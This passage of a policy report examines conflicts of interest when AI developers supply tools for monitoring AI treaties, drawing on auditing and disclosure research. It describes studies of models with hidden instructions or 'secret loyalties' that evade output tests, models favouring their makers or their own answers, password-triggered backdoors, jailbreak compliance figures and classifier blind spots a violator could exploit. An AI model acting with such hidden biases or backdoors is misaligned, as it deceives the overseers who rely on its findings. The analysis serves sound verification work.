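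Advice from the supplier's staff may leave no trace. Engineers often help customers interpret a tool, and one might tell an analyst that a certain power pattern usually means a cooling fault. If the analyst then closes the case, the tool's log will show a correct alert and the decision to close, but the reason will be missing unless someone wrote down the conversation. The engineer may be right and may sincerely want to help, but someone who works for a frontier developer will know more innocent explanations for that developer's readings than for a rival's. Research on auditors and credit raters, covered in the next section, gives reason to take this kind of influence seriously.

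### Why outputs rarely reveal intent

Gupta and colleagues checked their testing method by giving Claude models hidden instructions to behave in ten unusual ways. The method distinguished the instructed models from ordinary ones in nine of ten cases. It failed on self-promotion because the ordinary model already promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. An investigator who saw only the outputs could not have told which model had the instruction.

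Deliberate bias in a tool could also be hard to detect. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, use "secret loyalty" for a model that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its users or auditors. They report that developers can already train simple versions into open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and that these can evade tests based only on the model's answers. Policy Gradients applies the idea to intelligence work and warns that such a model could be "blind" to evidence against the actor it favours, but reports no case of an intelligence tool behaving this way.

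### Models that favour their makers

The research on favouritism covers chat, product ratings, computer code and the grading of text. Favouritism in these tasks makes some of the routes above more plausible, but it does not show that a tool's compliance analysis, such as reading power records or matching shipments to buildings, would also be slanted.

In the most relevant experiment, Finke and Casper collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of those companies' models about them, using 25 kinds of question. The questions included whether the story was accurate and whether it justified more regulation or a boycott. AI judges scored how favourable each answer was to the company in the story. Finke and Casper published their plan before running the experiment and accounted for how damaging each story was and how gentle each model was in general.

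Finke and Casper found that models from four companies were more lenient towards their own maker. On a scale from 0 (no favouritism) to 1 (the greatest possible favouritism), xAI's models scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. They found no such leniency in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. Within each of the four companies, the newest and most capable model was the least biased or among the least biased. That could be real progress, but Finke and Casper warn that newer models may also be better at recognising when they are being tested.

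A single answer would rarely reveal this bias, which appears only when someone compares many answers about many companies. For example, DeepSeek's V4 Pro answered that an allegation by OpenAI did not justify more regulation of DeepSeek, and reasonably pointed out that the allegation came from a direct competitor.

A keyword search suggested that Anthropic's models doubted whether a story was genuine in 22% of their answers about Anthropic, but in only 9% of those about other companies. Some of the stories were newer than the models' training data, which is a fair reason for doubt, but the overall result hardly changed when Finke and Casper adjusted for this. A monitoring tool that was quicker to suspect forgery in documents about its maker would be less likely to detect that company's violations.

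In the same experiment, however, Finke and Casper found no sign that the AI judges favoured their own makers when scoring answers without knowing which model had written them. The judges were following a detailed scoring guide, whereas the models answering the questions could choose what to emphasise. A tool that answers narrow questions under fixed rules would probably have less room to slant its findings than one that writes free-form summaries, although nobody has shown this for compliance work.

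A model's judgments can depend as much on which model it is told it is as on who made it. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries. In one, GPT-4o matched the names of AI models with good and bad words. When researchers queried it through OpenAI's programming interface without telling it which model it was, it favoured GPT over its rivals in 51% to 53% of answers, about what chance would produce. After a one-line instruction told it that it was ChatGPT, the figure rose to more than 90%. When told it was a rival model, it switched its preference almost completely to that rival.

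Lehr and colleagues then tested more practical decisions, including evaluations of security software, job candidates and medical chatbots. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o rated a security product built on GPT at 5.74 out of 7 and the same product built on Gemini at 5.62. When told it was Gemini, it rated the GPT version at 5.60 and the Gemini version at 5.88. Across all these decisions, the models' ratings favoured the option linked to their assigned identity 65.6% of the time. Telling them to be neutral reduced this only to 64.9%. The gaps in the ratings are small and the models are now old. Still, a supplier could create such a preference with one line of hidden instructions, perhaps without realising it.

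The problem can affect code as well as opinions. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) found that models writing code often used services from particular companies, such as Google's speech recognition, and rarely used popular alternatives. Sometimes they replaced a service in the user's existing code without permission. A monitoring tool that writes its own data-processing code could introduce a commercial preference in the same way, although replacing one speech service with another is very different from misjudging a data centre.

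### Models that judge their own work

Researchers studying AI judges first asked a more basic question, whether a model prefers its own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to compare summaries of news articles. All three tended to prefer their own. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own text better, their preference for it also grew.

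Later work has weakened the conclusion that models are biased towards themselves. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that capable models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. The preference is harmful when a model chooses its own answer even though it is worse. Stronger models made this mistake less often, but favoured themselves more strongly when they did.

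Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) raised a further objection in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* A model that cannot solve a problem is also likely to be a poor judge of the answers, so it may choose its own wrong answer out of uncertainty. To test this, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model and measured how often the judge chose that instead. Across reruns of four earlier studies, uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half the results lost statistical significance. But on one set of tasks, Google's small Gemma 2 model was still 23 percentage points more likely to choose its own inferior answer than another model's.

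A model's bias towards its own work may depend more on labels than on style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models select 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, so there was no writing style to recognise. Without labels, the models showed no general preference for their own selections after the researchers accounted for quality and for two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. Labelling a selection as the judge's own rather than another language model's raised its score by 0.29 to 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, whether or not the label was true. Scores moved in that direction for all ten judges.

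For a monitoring body, these results are fairly reassuring about hidden self-recognition but less reassuring about the effect of names. A tool that reads chip records has none of its own writing to favor, but the records may well name the company that made the tool.

### Home states and rival evaluators

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, looked for political bias when it tested Chinese models in 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. When testers used a common trick for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared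 with 8% for the American models.

The evaluator, CAISI, also had an interest in the result. Its task includes advancing American leadership in AI, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results by saying that "American AI dominates". NIST's summary gives no corresponding figure for misleading American narratives, so readers cannot tell from it whether American models favour their own government. This does not make the DeepSeek figures wrong, but a Chinese official would raise the same objection to them as the accused state in the opening example.

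Although CAISI has a stake in the outcome, it has also published results that are less convenient for Washington. In its later evaluation of DeepSeek V4, NIST called the model China's most capable to date and reported that it scored 97% on one mathematics test, compared with 92% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

In the best-known example of this, two direct competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models in the summer of 2025 and published the results in August. That same month, Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools over an alleged breach of its terms of service, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

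OpenAI and Anthropic each reported results that favoured the other. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models did slightly better than its own o3 model when a user's request conflicted with the operator's instructions. Claude did worse on several tests of resistance to misuse, and it refused up to 70% of questions in tests of whether models invent facts. Anthropic rated o3 as better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4 on most measures but was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

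The exercise also revealed the kind of accidental bias that could affect a monitoring tool. OpenAI had developed some of the prompts by looking for weaknesses in its own models, which probably made those prompts easier for Claude. On one misuse test, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI had allowed for errors by its automatic grader. In Anthropic's half, Claude models did much of the scoring, and the set-up may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. The companies disclosed these problems themselves.

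The exercise is evidence against the assumption that a competitor's tool must produce a hostile result. But both companies knew that their rival would publish too, and each had a reputation for fairness to protect. A supplier of monitoring tools might work in secret, on evidence that the accused company never sees. The stakes would also be higher, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic risked losing the right to train a model over the other's test scores.

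## Evidence from auditing, credit rating and cyber reporting

Auditors, credit raters and cybersecurity companies have long sold judgments they had a stake in. Researchers have measured how much that stake changed the judgments, and in one of these industries they tested remedies experimentally. Each industry differs from AI monitoring in important ways, but nobody has comparable measurements for AI monitoring tools.

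### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit. The plants in the study chose and paid a private audit firm. The written rules were strict. A firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while an honest one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

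The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. For about half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so a plant could no longer shop for a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid every auditor the same fee, 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors knew the odds of a repeat visit but not which plants would get one. The colleges never audited this class of plant themselves, so they were not competing for the auditors' business.
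4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that 59% were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

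Under the new system, that figure fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so better recruitment cannot explain the improvement. Some false reporting continued, however. Under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

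The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mainly in waste water. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants also faced the greatest risk of severe action, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over.

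Duflo and colleagues introduced the reforms as a package, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. But reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors at old-system plants became more accurate after a repeat visit to one of their clients.

The Gujarat auditors' conflict came from their fees, so having someone else pay them could remove it. A supplier of monitoring tools may own shares in the company under review or compete with it, and changing who pays the supplier would not remove that interest. The colleges could also remeasure the same chimney ten days later, whereas a secret training run may be over by then.

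### Bond ratings after 1974

Payment can also influence professionals whose reports face more public scrutiny. In 1970, Moody's began charging the issuers of the bonds it rated, while its competitor Standard & Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) used this gap as a natural experiment to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

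Before S&P switched, Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating or probably paid higher fees. Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, so a general change in the bond market cannot easily explain the rise.

On average, S&P's ratings rose by a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a whole category. This lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. An investor looking at one bond could not have detected the change, which Jiang and colleagues were able to find because they had a second rating for every bond.

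Agreement with Moody's does not show which ratings were right, because S&P might have been too harsh before 1974. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends charging issuers, concluding that this produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It found that even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, those with better ratings defaulted less often over ten years, which is good evidence that the ratings had some value. But an agency could raise every rating by one step and still rank the bonds correctly. A correct ranking is not enough for a monitoring body, which has to decide whether a site crossed a fixed limit.

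Bond issuers pay for their own ratings, but a monitored party would not normally pay for an alert about itself. The closest match in AI monitoring is a supplier that earns much of its income by selling other products or services to a monitored party, as a chip maker or cloud company might.

### Victims missing from cyber-threat reports

Cybersecurity companies investigate hidden activity by states, much as the supplier of a monitoring tool would. Governments and academics use the free reports these companies publish on hacking campaigns because they have few other sources. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay coded 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018 for *A tale of two cybers*. Of these, 629 came from companies and 71 from independent research centres.

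Only 82 of the company reports, or 13%, mentioned a targeted threat to civil society, which includes activists, journalists and non-governmental organisations. Just 22 made such a threat their main subject. Eight company reports traced the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, although Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, had found signs of such spyware in 51 countries by 2018. When companies blamed a state in their reports for an attack on civil society, they named China, Russia or Iran 88% of the time. The independent centres also described campaigns by Mexico, Ethiopia and several Gulf states.

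The victims missing from company reports had little money to spend on security. Maschmeyer and colleagues argue that public reports are mainly advertisements for paid services, so companies prefer to report on sophisticated attacks against victims who resemble their customers. Of 57 company reports that discussed APT28, a hacking group that US prosecutors have linked to Russian military intelligence, only 15 mentioned civil society and two gave it priority. Yet when SecureWorks broke down the targets of an APT28 campaign in 2016, activists, journalists and NGOs made up 36%. In a report on a different group, Trend Micro listed a web address containing "tibetnews" among the technical traces but did not discuss Tibetan targets.

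Even if every one of these reports were free of errors, a reader could still get the wrong idea of who was under attack. Maschmeyer and colleagues call this a failure "of omission rather than commission".

The study has its own conflict of interest, because Deibert directs Citizen Lab, whose investigations supplied all three of the detailed case studies. The researchers acknowledge that the independent centres also choose their subjects. The counts can't prove a motive either, since companies that mostly watch their customers' networks may see fewer attacks on anyone else. Reporting may also have improved since the study. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2024) cites Microsoft's finding that NGOs and think tanks were the second most targeted sector in 2023.

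A monitoring tool could develop the same gap if its supplier decided which sites received fresh satellite images. A tool that examines only half of a company's sites will miss every violation at the other half, even if all its alerts are correct. An accuracy test on the sites it examined would not reveal the problem. The monitoring body can prevent this by drawing up the list of sites itself and counting how often the tool examines each company's sites.

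### Bias that professionals do not notice

A Gujarat auditor who invented a reading knew it was false. But in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) describe a process they call moral seduction, in which professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict has compromised them. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) compared people's public statements with their private judgments. Affiliation with an interested party influenced both, even when people had clear incentives to be objective. The participants apparently believed their own biased assessments.

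This seems to conflict with the results from Gujarat, where better incentives worked, but the difference may lie in the task. An auditor who skips a measurement knows what honest work would require, and a bonus can make that work worth doing. A bonus for honesty has little effect on someone weighing ambiguous evidence, who may already think the biased answer is the honest one.

If that explanation is right, paying for accuracy should help more with chip counts and power readings than with deciding whether an odd power pattern means a cooling fault. A supplier's signed declaration of impartiality would also be limited evidence of unbiased work, because an engineer could sign it sincerely and still favour their employer.

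### When disclosure backfires

The easiest remedy is to tell the people who use the advice about the conflict. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment that tested this with 147 students and jars of coins, and Cain's dissertation gives the full results. Advisors examined each jar closely and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and then made their own guess.

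Estimators guessed the value of jars worth $18.16 on average, and earned more for accurate guesses. One group of advisors also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while the other two groups earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of those two groups, the estimator saw a note in large type on how the advisor was paid.

| Advisor earned more for | Average advice | Average guess | Average error |
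|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 | $5.25 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 | $5.14 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure led advisors to inflate their advice more. Cain suggests they felt freer to exaggerate after giving a warning, or exaggerated to offset the distrust they expected. Estimators discounted the advice, but by too little. The average guess in the disclosed group looks very accurate only because the students tended to undervalue the jars, which partly cancelled the inflated advice. Individual guesses were further from the truth.

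Cain also describes an experiment with 112 students who answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer. Some of them read a warning that the suggestion came from someone trying to push the student's answer up or down. Students' answers still moved toward the suggestions, and the warnings had no significant effect. An analyst who sees an alert with a note about the supplier's interests may also find it hard to discount the alert.

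Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that disclosure can help if advisors can refuse the conflict of interest. Their advisors knew how many dots on a large grid were filled in, while the people they advised saw only a small corner of it. But when advisors had no choice about their pay, they overstated the number by an average of 92 dots with disclosure and 29 without it.

Sah and Loewenstein then let a new group of advisors choose between pay that rewarded accuracy and pay that rewarded high guesses. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflicted pay. That fell to 33% when they had to disclose their choice, and the share of advice recipients who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. A third experiment with 248 advisors produced a similar result, and voluntary disclosure worked about as well as compulsory. But the advisors who accepted the conflict still gave heavily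 inflated advice after disclosing it. People received better advice mainly because more advisors had avoided the conflict.

Some conflicts are much easier to give up than others. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research on US states that disclosed drug companies' payments to doctors. Payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 but rose for those who had accepted more. A supplier might likewise drop a small consulting contract with a monitored party to keep its entry in the interest register short. Google is unlikely to sell its stake in Anthropic for that reason, and a supplier that is itself a frontier developer cannot give up that conflict.

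*The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found in six experiments that disclosing a conflict of interest could reduce trust in advice while increasing the pressure to follow it, because people felt obliged to help the advisor. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure reduced bias in some settings and increased it in others, depending on whether advisors thought they were supposed to put their clients' interests or their own first. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023), a review, recommends involving a third party and encouraging people to deliberate.

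An analyst should therefore learn about a supplier's interests from the monitoring body's own register and reach a decision without the supplier's engineer in the room. A buyer who consults the register can also reject a supplier or ask for a second assessment, whereas the students with the coin jars could not choose another advisor.

### How far reputation protects the buyer

A large supplier can argue that shading its findings would be bad business. It sells its models to thousands of companies and governments that need to trust the results, and one proven case would put those sales at risk. If a false finding would be worth $1 billion to the supplier and exposure would cost it $20 billion, shading would lose money on average when the chance of exposure was above 5%. On this argument, a big frontier developer may be a safer supplier than a small specialist because it has more to lose.

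The argument works best when customers discover errors and can easily change suppliers. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy earned higher fees, even in Gujarat. They also think that each firm has more reason to protect its reputation in a market with a few large firms, but they note that US experience suggests this is not enough without oversight.

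Reputation can also reward the wrong behaviour. In Gujarat, plants chose their auditors, so an audit firm could win business by being known as lenient. A supplier that earns far more from monitored parties than from the monitoring body might prefer to be known as easy to deal with.

Secrecy makes exposure less likely. An intelligence agency that catches its supplier slanting its findings may say nothing, because a public complaint would reveal the agency's methods. If so, the supplier would lose one contract, but its other customers would not find out why.

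Rare violations weaken the argument further. In the earlier example, the supplier's side committed 2 violations a year and the biased tool caught 60% of them instead of 90%. Over five years, the biased tool would miss 4 of the 10 violations on average, while an unbiased one would miss 1. An unbiased tool would miss 4 or more only about 1% of the time, so such a record would look very bad for the supplier. But to see that record, the monitoring body would need to learn about all 10 violations from other sources. If it learned of only 5, the biased tool would typically have missed 2 of them. An unbiased tool would do at least that badly about 8% of the time, so the supplier could plausibly blame bad luck.

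False accusations are easier to expose than leniency, because the accused company will complain. Concern for its reputation should therefore deter a supplier from falsely accusing rivals more than from being lenient towards itself or the companies it has invested in.

### Which remedies carry over to software

Repeat checks should work even better for software than they did in Gujarat, because a second tool can read exactly the same file as the first, while conditions at a plant could change before the colleges arrived. The second tool should come from a firm with no stake in the case and use a different underlying model, or it may repeat the same mistake. The supplier also must not know which cases the monitoring body will recheck. A repeat check cannot recover evidence that nobody collected, so the monitoring body still has to control which sites it covers.

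Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only a handful of companies make the best AI models. A simple lottery would sometimes assign a company to monitor its own data centre. The monitoring body could exclude suppliers with a known interest in each site and draw at random from the rest, if any remain. Random assignment would also help the body detect shading, because each supplier would receive a similar mix of cases and unusual results would stand out.

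A central fund can pay for monitoring tools as easily as one paid for pollution audits. If all parties to a treaty contributed, the supplier would not depend on any single state for payment. The fund would not remove the conflicts created by the supplier's shares, competing products or sales to monitored parties, which are likely to be larger.

Bonuses for accuracy depend on someone later establishing the truth. Inspectors can test a power meter against their own, but it is much harder to verify the results of a search for secret data centres. The bonus must also account for false alarms, since a supplier paid only for the violations it found would gain by flagging almost everything. Bonuses also take longer to improve software than to change people's behaviour, because an auditor can start reporting honestly on the day a bonus begins, while a finished model will keep making the same errors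 until its supplier changes it.

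## Choosing who builds and runs the tool

AI companies usually train a model, run it on their own computers and sell access to it. A monitoring body can split these jobs between different organisations. Each way of dividing the work removes some of the supplier's opportunities for shading and leaves others.

The table compares five arrangements. Only the capability gap for open-weight models comes from measurements, and the other entries are judgements.

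| Arrangement | Independence from the maker | Capability | Cost | Likely view of the accused state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model hosted by its maker | Very low | Highest | Low fees, little equipment | Hostile if the maker is a rival or answers to a rival state |
| Closed model on government machines | Moderate | High, but older between updates | Secure servers and specialist staff | Hostile, because the accusing government controls the tool |
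| Open-weight model run by the monitoring body | High in use, none in training | Roughly three to six months behind | Servers and engineers | Mixed: it can examine the same model but may distrust the maker |
| Tool built jointly by the parties | High | Good for sensors, unproven for large models | Years of negotiation and development | Favourable, since it helped to build the tool |
| Tool built by a neutral institute | Depends on its funding, staff and components | Probably low for large models | A permanent budget | Favourable if it has a say in running the institute |

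### Closed models

The maker of a closed model keeps the trained parameters private, so customers normally send their evidence to the maker's computers. The maker could then learn which sites a monitoring body suspects. If the maker is itself being monitored, it might see questions about its own data centre weeks before an inspector arrives. It can promise not to look, but the monitoring body would struggle to prove afterwards that nobody did. The maker could also withdraw the model halfway through an investigation, so the monitoring body's contract with the maker needs strong exit terms.

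Some makers will install a closed model where only the customer can reach it. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had set up GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies in a cloud isolated from the internet. If a government runs such a model on its own machines, the maker cannot read the government's questions, and only government staff can install updates. But it still knows little about how the maker trained the model, and the contract may forbid the government to examine the model's parameters.

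Buyers may be able to negotiate better access. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, note that Microsoft and Huawei already let governments see source code in tightly controlled premises. A maker could offer a similar room where outside experts could run their own tests on a model's parameters, though the experts would learn less from this than they do from source code.

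An accused state may like a model installed on the accusing government's machines even less than one hosted by its maker. Installing the model makes it harder for the maker to interfere, but it also lets the accusing government's officials rewrite the model's instructions without outsiders noticing. An intelligence agency can accept this, but a treaty body would have to own the machines itself and let the parties inspect the logs.

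### How far open models trail closed ones

A monitoring body that uses an open-weight model gains control but loses some capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures that loss in days by looking up when a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score on an index that combines many tests.

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they keep private, so a monitored party could be further ahead than the public scores show.

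Other estimates are less favourable to open models. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, which may make the gap look smaller than it is. A monitoring body's evidence will be private, so the larger gap may be the better guide. None of these comparisons tested models on monitoring work.

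The body will also need time to test a model before relying on it. If testing takes six months, an open model that starts three months behind will be about nine months behind the newest closed models when it enters service. A closed model that went through the same tests without updates would be six months behind.

A gap of this size may do less harm than a serious conflict of interest. Suppose it lowers a tool's detection rate from 90% to 85%, so that the open model misses an average of 1.5 out of 10 violations instead of 1. The biased tool in the earlier example missed 4 out of 10 on its supplier's side. The 85% is invented, and a body would have to measure the loss on its own evidence. For hard tasks, such as finding a training run that a state has hidden well, the gap could do more harm than the conflict of interest.

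Fees are unlikely to decide the choice. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives Moonshot's price as $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model reads and $10 per million that it writes, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. If a body reviews 500 sites a year, and the model reads 20 million tokens and writes 1 million for each, the annual bill is about $25,000 for Kimi and $50,000 for Opus, both small sums for a government. But Moonshot's price is for using the model on Moonshot's computers, and a body that does this gives up the main advantage of open weights. A body that runs Kimi itself needs servers and engineers, which will probably cost much more than either bill.

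### What a downloaded model still carries

A body that holds a model's weights can keep using the model whatever its maker does. It can store the exact version that produced each alert and rerun old cases years later. The accused state can download the same weights, apply the same instructions to the same evidence and see whether it gets the same alert. Models sometimes give slightly different answers between runs, so the two sides would have to agree on settings and on how much variation to accept. Baker and colleagues outline ways to control this variation.

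A downloaded model keeps any bias it acquired in training. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, yet in Finke and Casper's experiment they were the second most lenient towards their own maker. A maker could also plant a bias on purpose, for example by training a model to ignore its rules whenever it sees a secret password, as Scher and Thiergart describe. A monitoring body could have all the model's weights and still never discover the password. Further training might weaken a bias, but the body would struggle to confirm that it was gone.

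The companies behind the leading open models also have conflicting interests. Moonshot would be a monitored party under most agreements that covered China, and Chinese law obliges it to support state intelligence work. It also had a commercial reason to give away an earlier model, Kimi K3. Other organisations could run the model on their own computers, which would spread it beyond Moonshot's limited capacity and help the company compete with American ones (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Amazon, which makes Ergo, owns shares in Anthropic, and many findings against Anthropic would lower their value.

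A monitoring body can take advantage of these differing interests by running Kimi and Ergo on the same evidence. If both flag a Chinese site, China can't easily blame American bias. If only Ergo flags it, the analysts know to examine that site more closely. Agreement between the two would still be weaker evidence than it seems, because models that learned from similar text can make the same mistakes. One developer may also have used distillation, training its model on the outputs of another company's model, which can pass on some of that model's leanings.

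Open weights create a further problem because the monitored party has them too. A company could run its own records through the model and keep adjusting the records until the alerts stop. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers might publish some technical details for outside review and keep others secret. Here, the body could name the model but withhold its exact instructions and alert thresholds until it raises an alert, then reveal them to the accused party. The body would have to fix the instructions and thresholds in advance, or the accused party could say they had been chosen to fit the case.

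### Building a tool together

If no company is acceptable to both sides, the parties can try to build their own tool, such as the mutually trusted AI evaluator that Scher and Thiergart suggest. In 2024 they estimated that AI systems able to do this work were one to four years away, and warned that a sufficiently capable system might not be trustworthy. They do not say whose model the evaluator would start from. Two governments would probably adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch, which would bring back the problem of its maker's interests.

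Two states that trained a model together could agree on the data and code, keep a full record of the training, and later re-run samples of it, as in compute accounting. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running training this way to check whether a country has trained its models to follow agreed rules of behaviour. The method could expose undeclared training data, but it would not reveal a bias in data that both sides had approved.

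They also describe a less ambitious tool. One country writes a classifier, a small model that sorts material into permitted and prohibited, and a second country runs it on all the inputs and outputs of its own AI models. The second country makes sure the classifier can send back only a word or two, such as "not permitted". Flagged material could go to a committee with members from several countries, working on computers without outside connections.

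Scher and Thiergart think such a classifier could miss most prohibited requests and still be useful, because a serious violation would take many requests. If it catches only 5% of them and a violation takes 100, the chance of catching at least one is 99.4%. But this assumes that the misses are independent. If the classifier's author has left a blind spot for one kind of request, a violator who knows about it can make all 100 requests of that kind and avoid detection. The operating country, in turn, cannot rule out a bias toward false alarms, because the proposal deliberately hides the classifier's workings from it.

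Harack and colleagues propose running sensitive checks in a neutral data centre. Both sides would examine the hardware and review the code, and nothing would enter or leave without both sides' consent. The checks could be as complex as having an AI system read text or watch video, but Harack and colleagues do not say in that passage who would train the system. They do suggest that human assessors might be banned for several years from working for any state or key AI firm. Applying a similar rule to the AI system would exclude most of the companies able to build a good one.

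For sensors and network taps, Baker and colleagues advise that all parties should use the same design, which should be as simple as possible, open to inspection and perhaps jointly developed. The monitored party would watch the manufacturing, scan the finished devices and take apart a random sample. The verifier would want suppliers that it trusts, and could run the same calculation on devices from several of them. A hidden fault in one device would then produce differing results, unless the suppliers had coordinated. Baker and colleagues expressly limit their study to verification methods and leave open which organisations should carry them out.

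Nuclear specialists have argued for decades about whose equipment inspectors should use to verify warheads. Inspectors must measure an object's radiation to confirm that it is a real warhead, but the full measurements could reveal its design. The host fears that an instrument brought by the inspectors will record secrets, while the inspectors fear that one supplied by the host will identify a fake as real.

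Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began working on this problem together in 2007. In the UK–Norway Initiative, their experts jointly designed an instrument that measured radiation but displayed only a green or red light. They kept its electronics simple so that both sides could examine them. The host would probably never let inspectors take away an instrument that had been near a warhead, so the inspectors would have to check identical copies instead.

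Inspecting an AI data centre poses a similar problem because its operator has secrets to protect and a reason to deceive inspectors. A tap that reports only whether a chip log matches the declared work could follow the Norwegian and British approach quite closely. The approach would not work for a model that analyses satellite images, contracts and interviews, because that task is too broad for a simple device. The project is also weak evidence about rivals, since Britain and Norway are allies and practised with stand-ins instead of real warheads.

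### Taking devices apart at random

Suppose a factory delivers ten network taps, two of them rigged. The inspectors choose four at random and take them apart. The chance that the first is clean is 8 in 10. As long as each tap turns out to be clean, the chances for the next three are 7 in 9, 6 in 8 and 5 in 7. The chance that all four are clean is the product of these four numbers, which is one-third, so the inspectors have a two-thirds chance of finding at least one rigged tap.

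| Taps taken apart | Taps left to use | Chance of finding one if two are rigged | Chance if only one is rigged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 38% | 20% |
| 4 | 6 | 67% | 40% |
| 6 | 4 | 87% | 60% |
| 8 | 2 | 98% | 80% |

A supplier that rigged two taps in each of three such deliveries would have only a 4% chance of escaping detection every time. Larger deliveries also help. If 20 of 100 taps are rigged, taking apart 10 gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one. The inspectors must choose the taps after delivery, by a method that both sides trust, because a supplier that knew in advance which taps they would choose could leave those unrigged.

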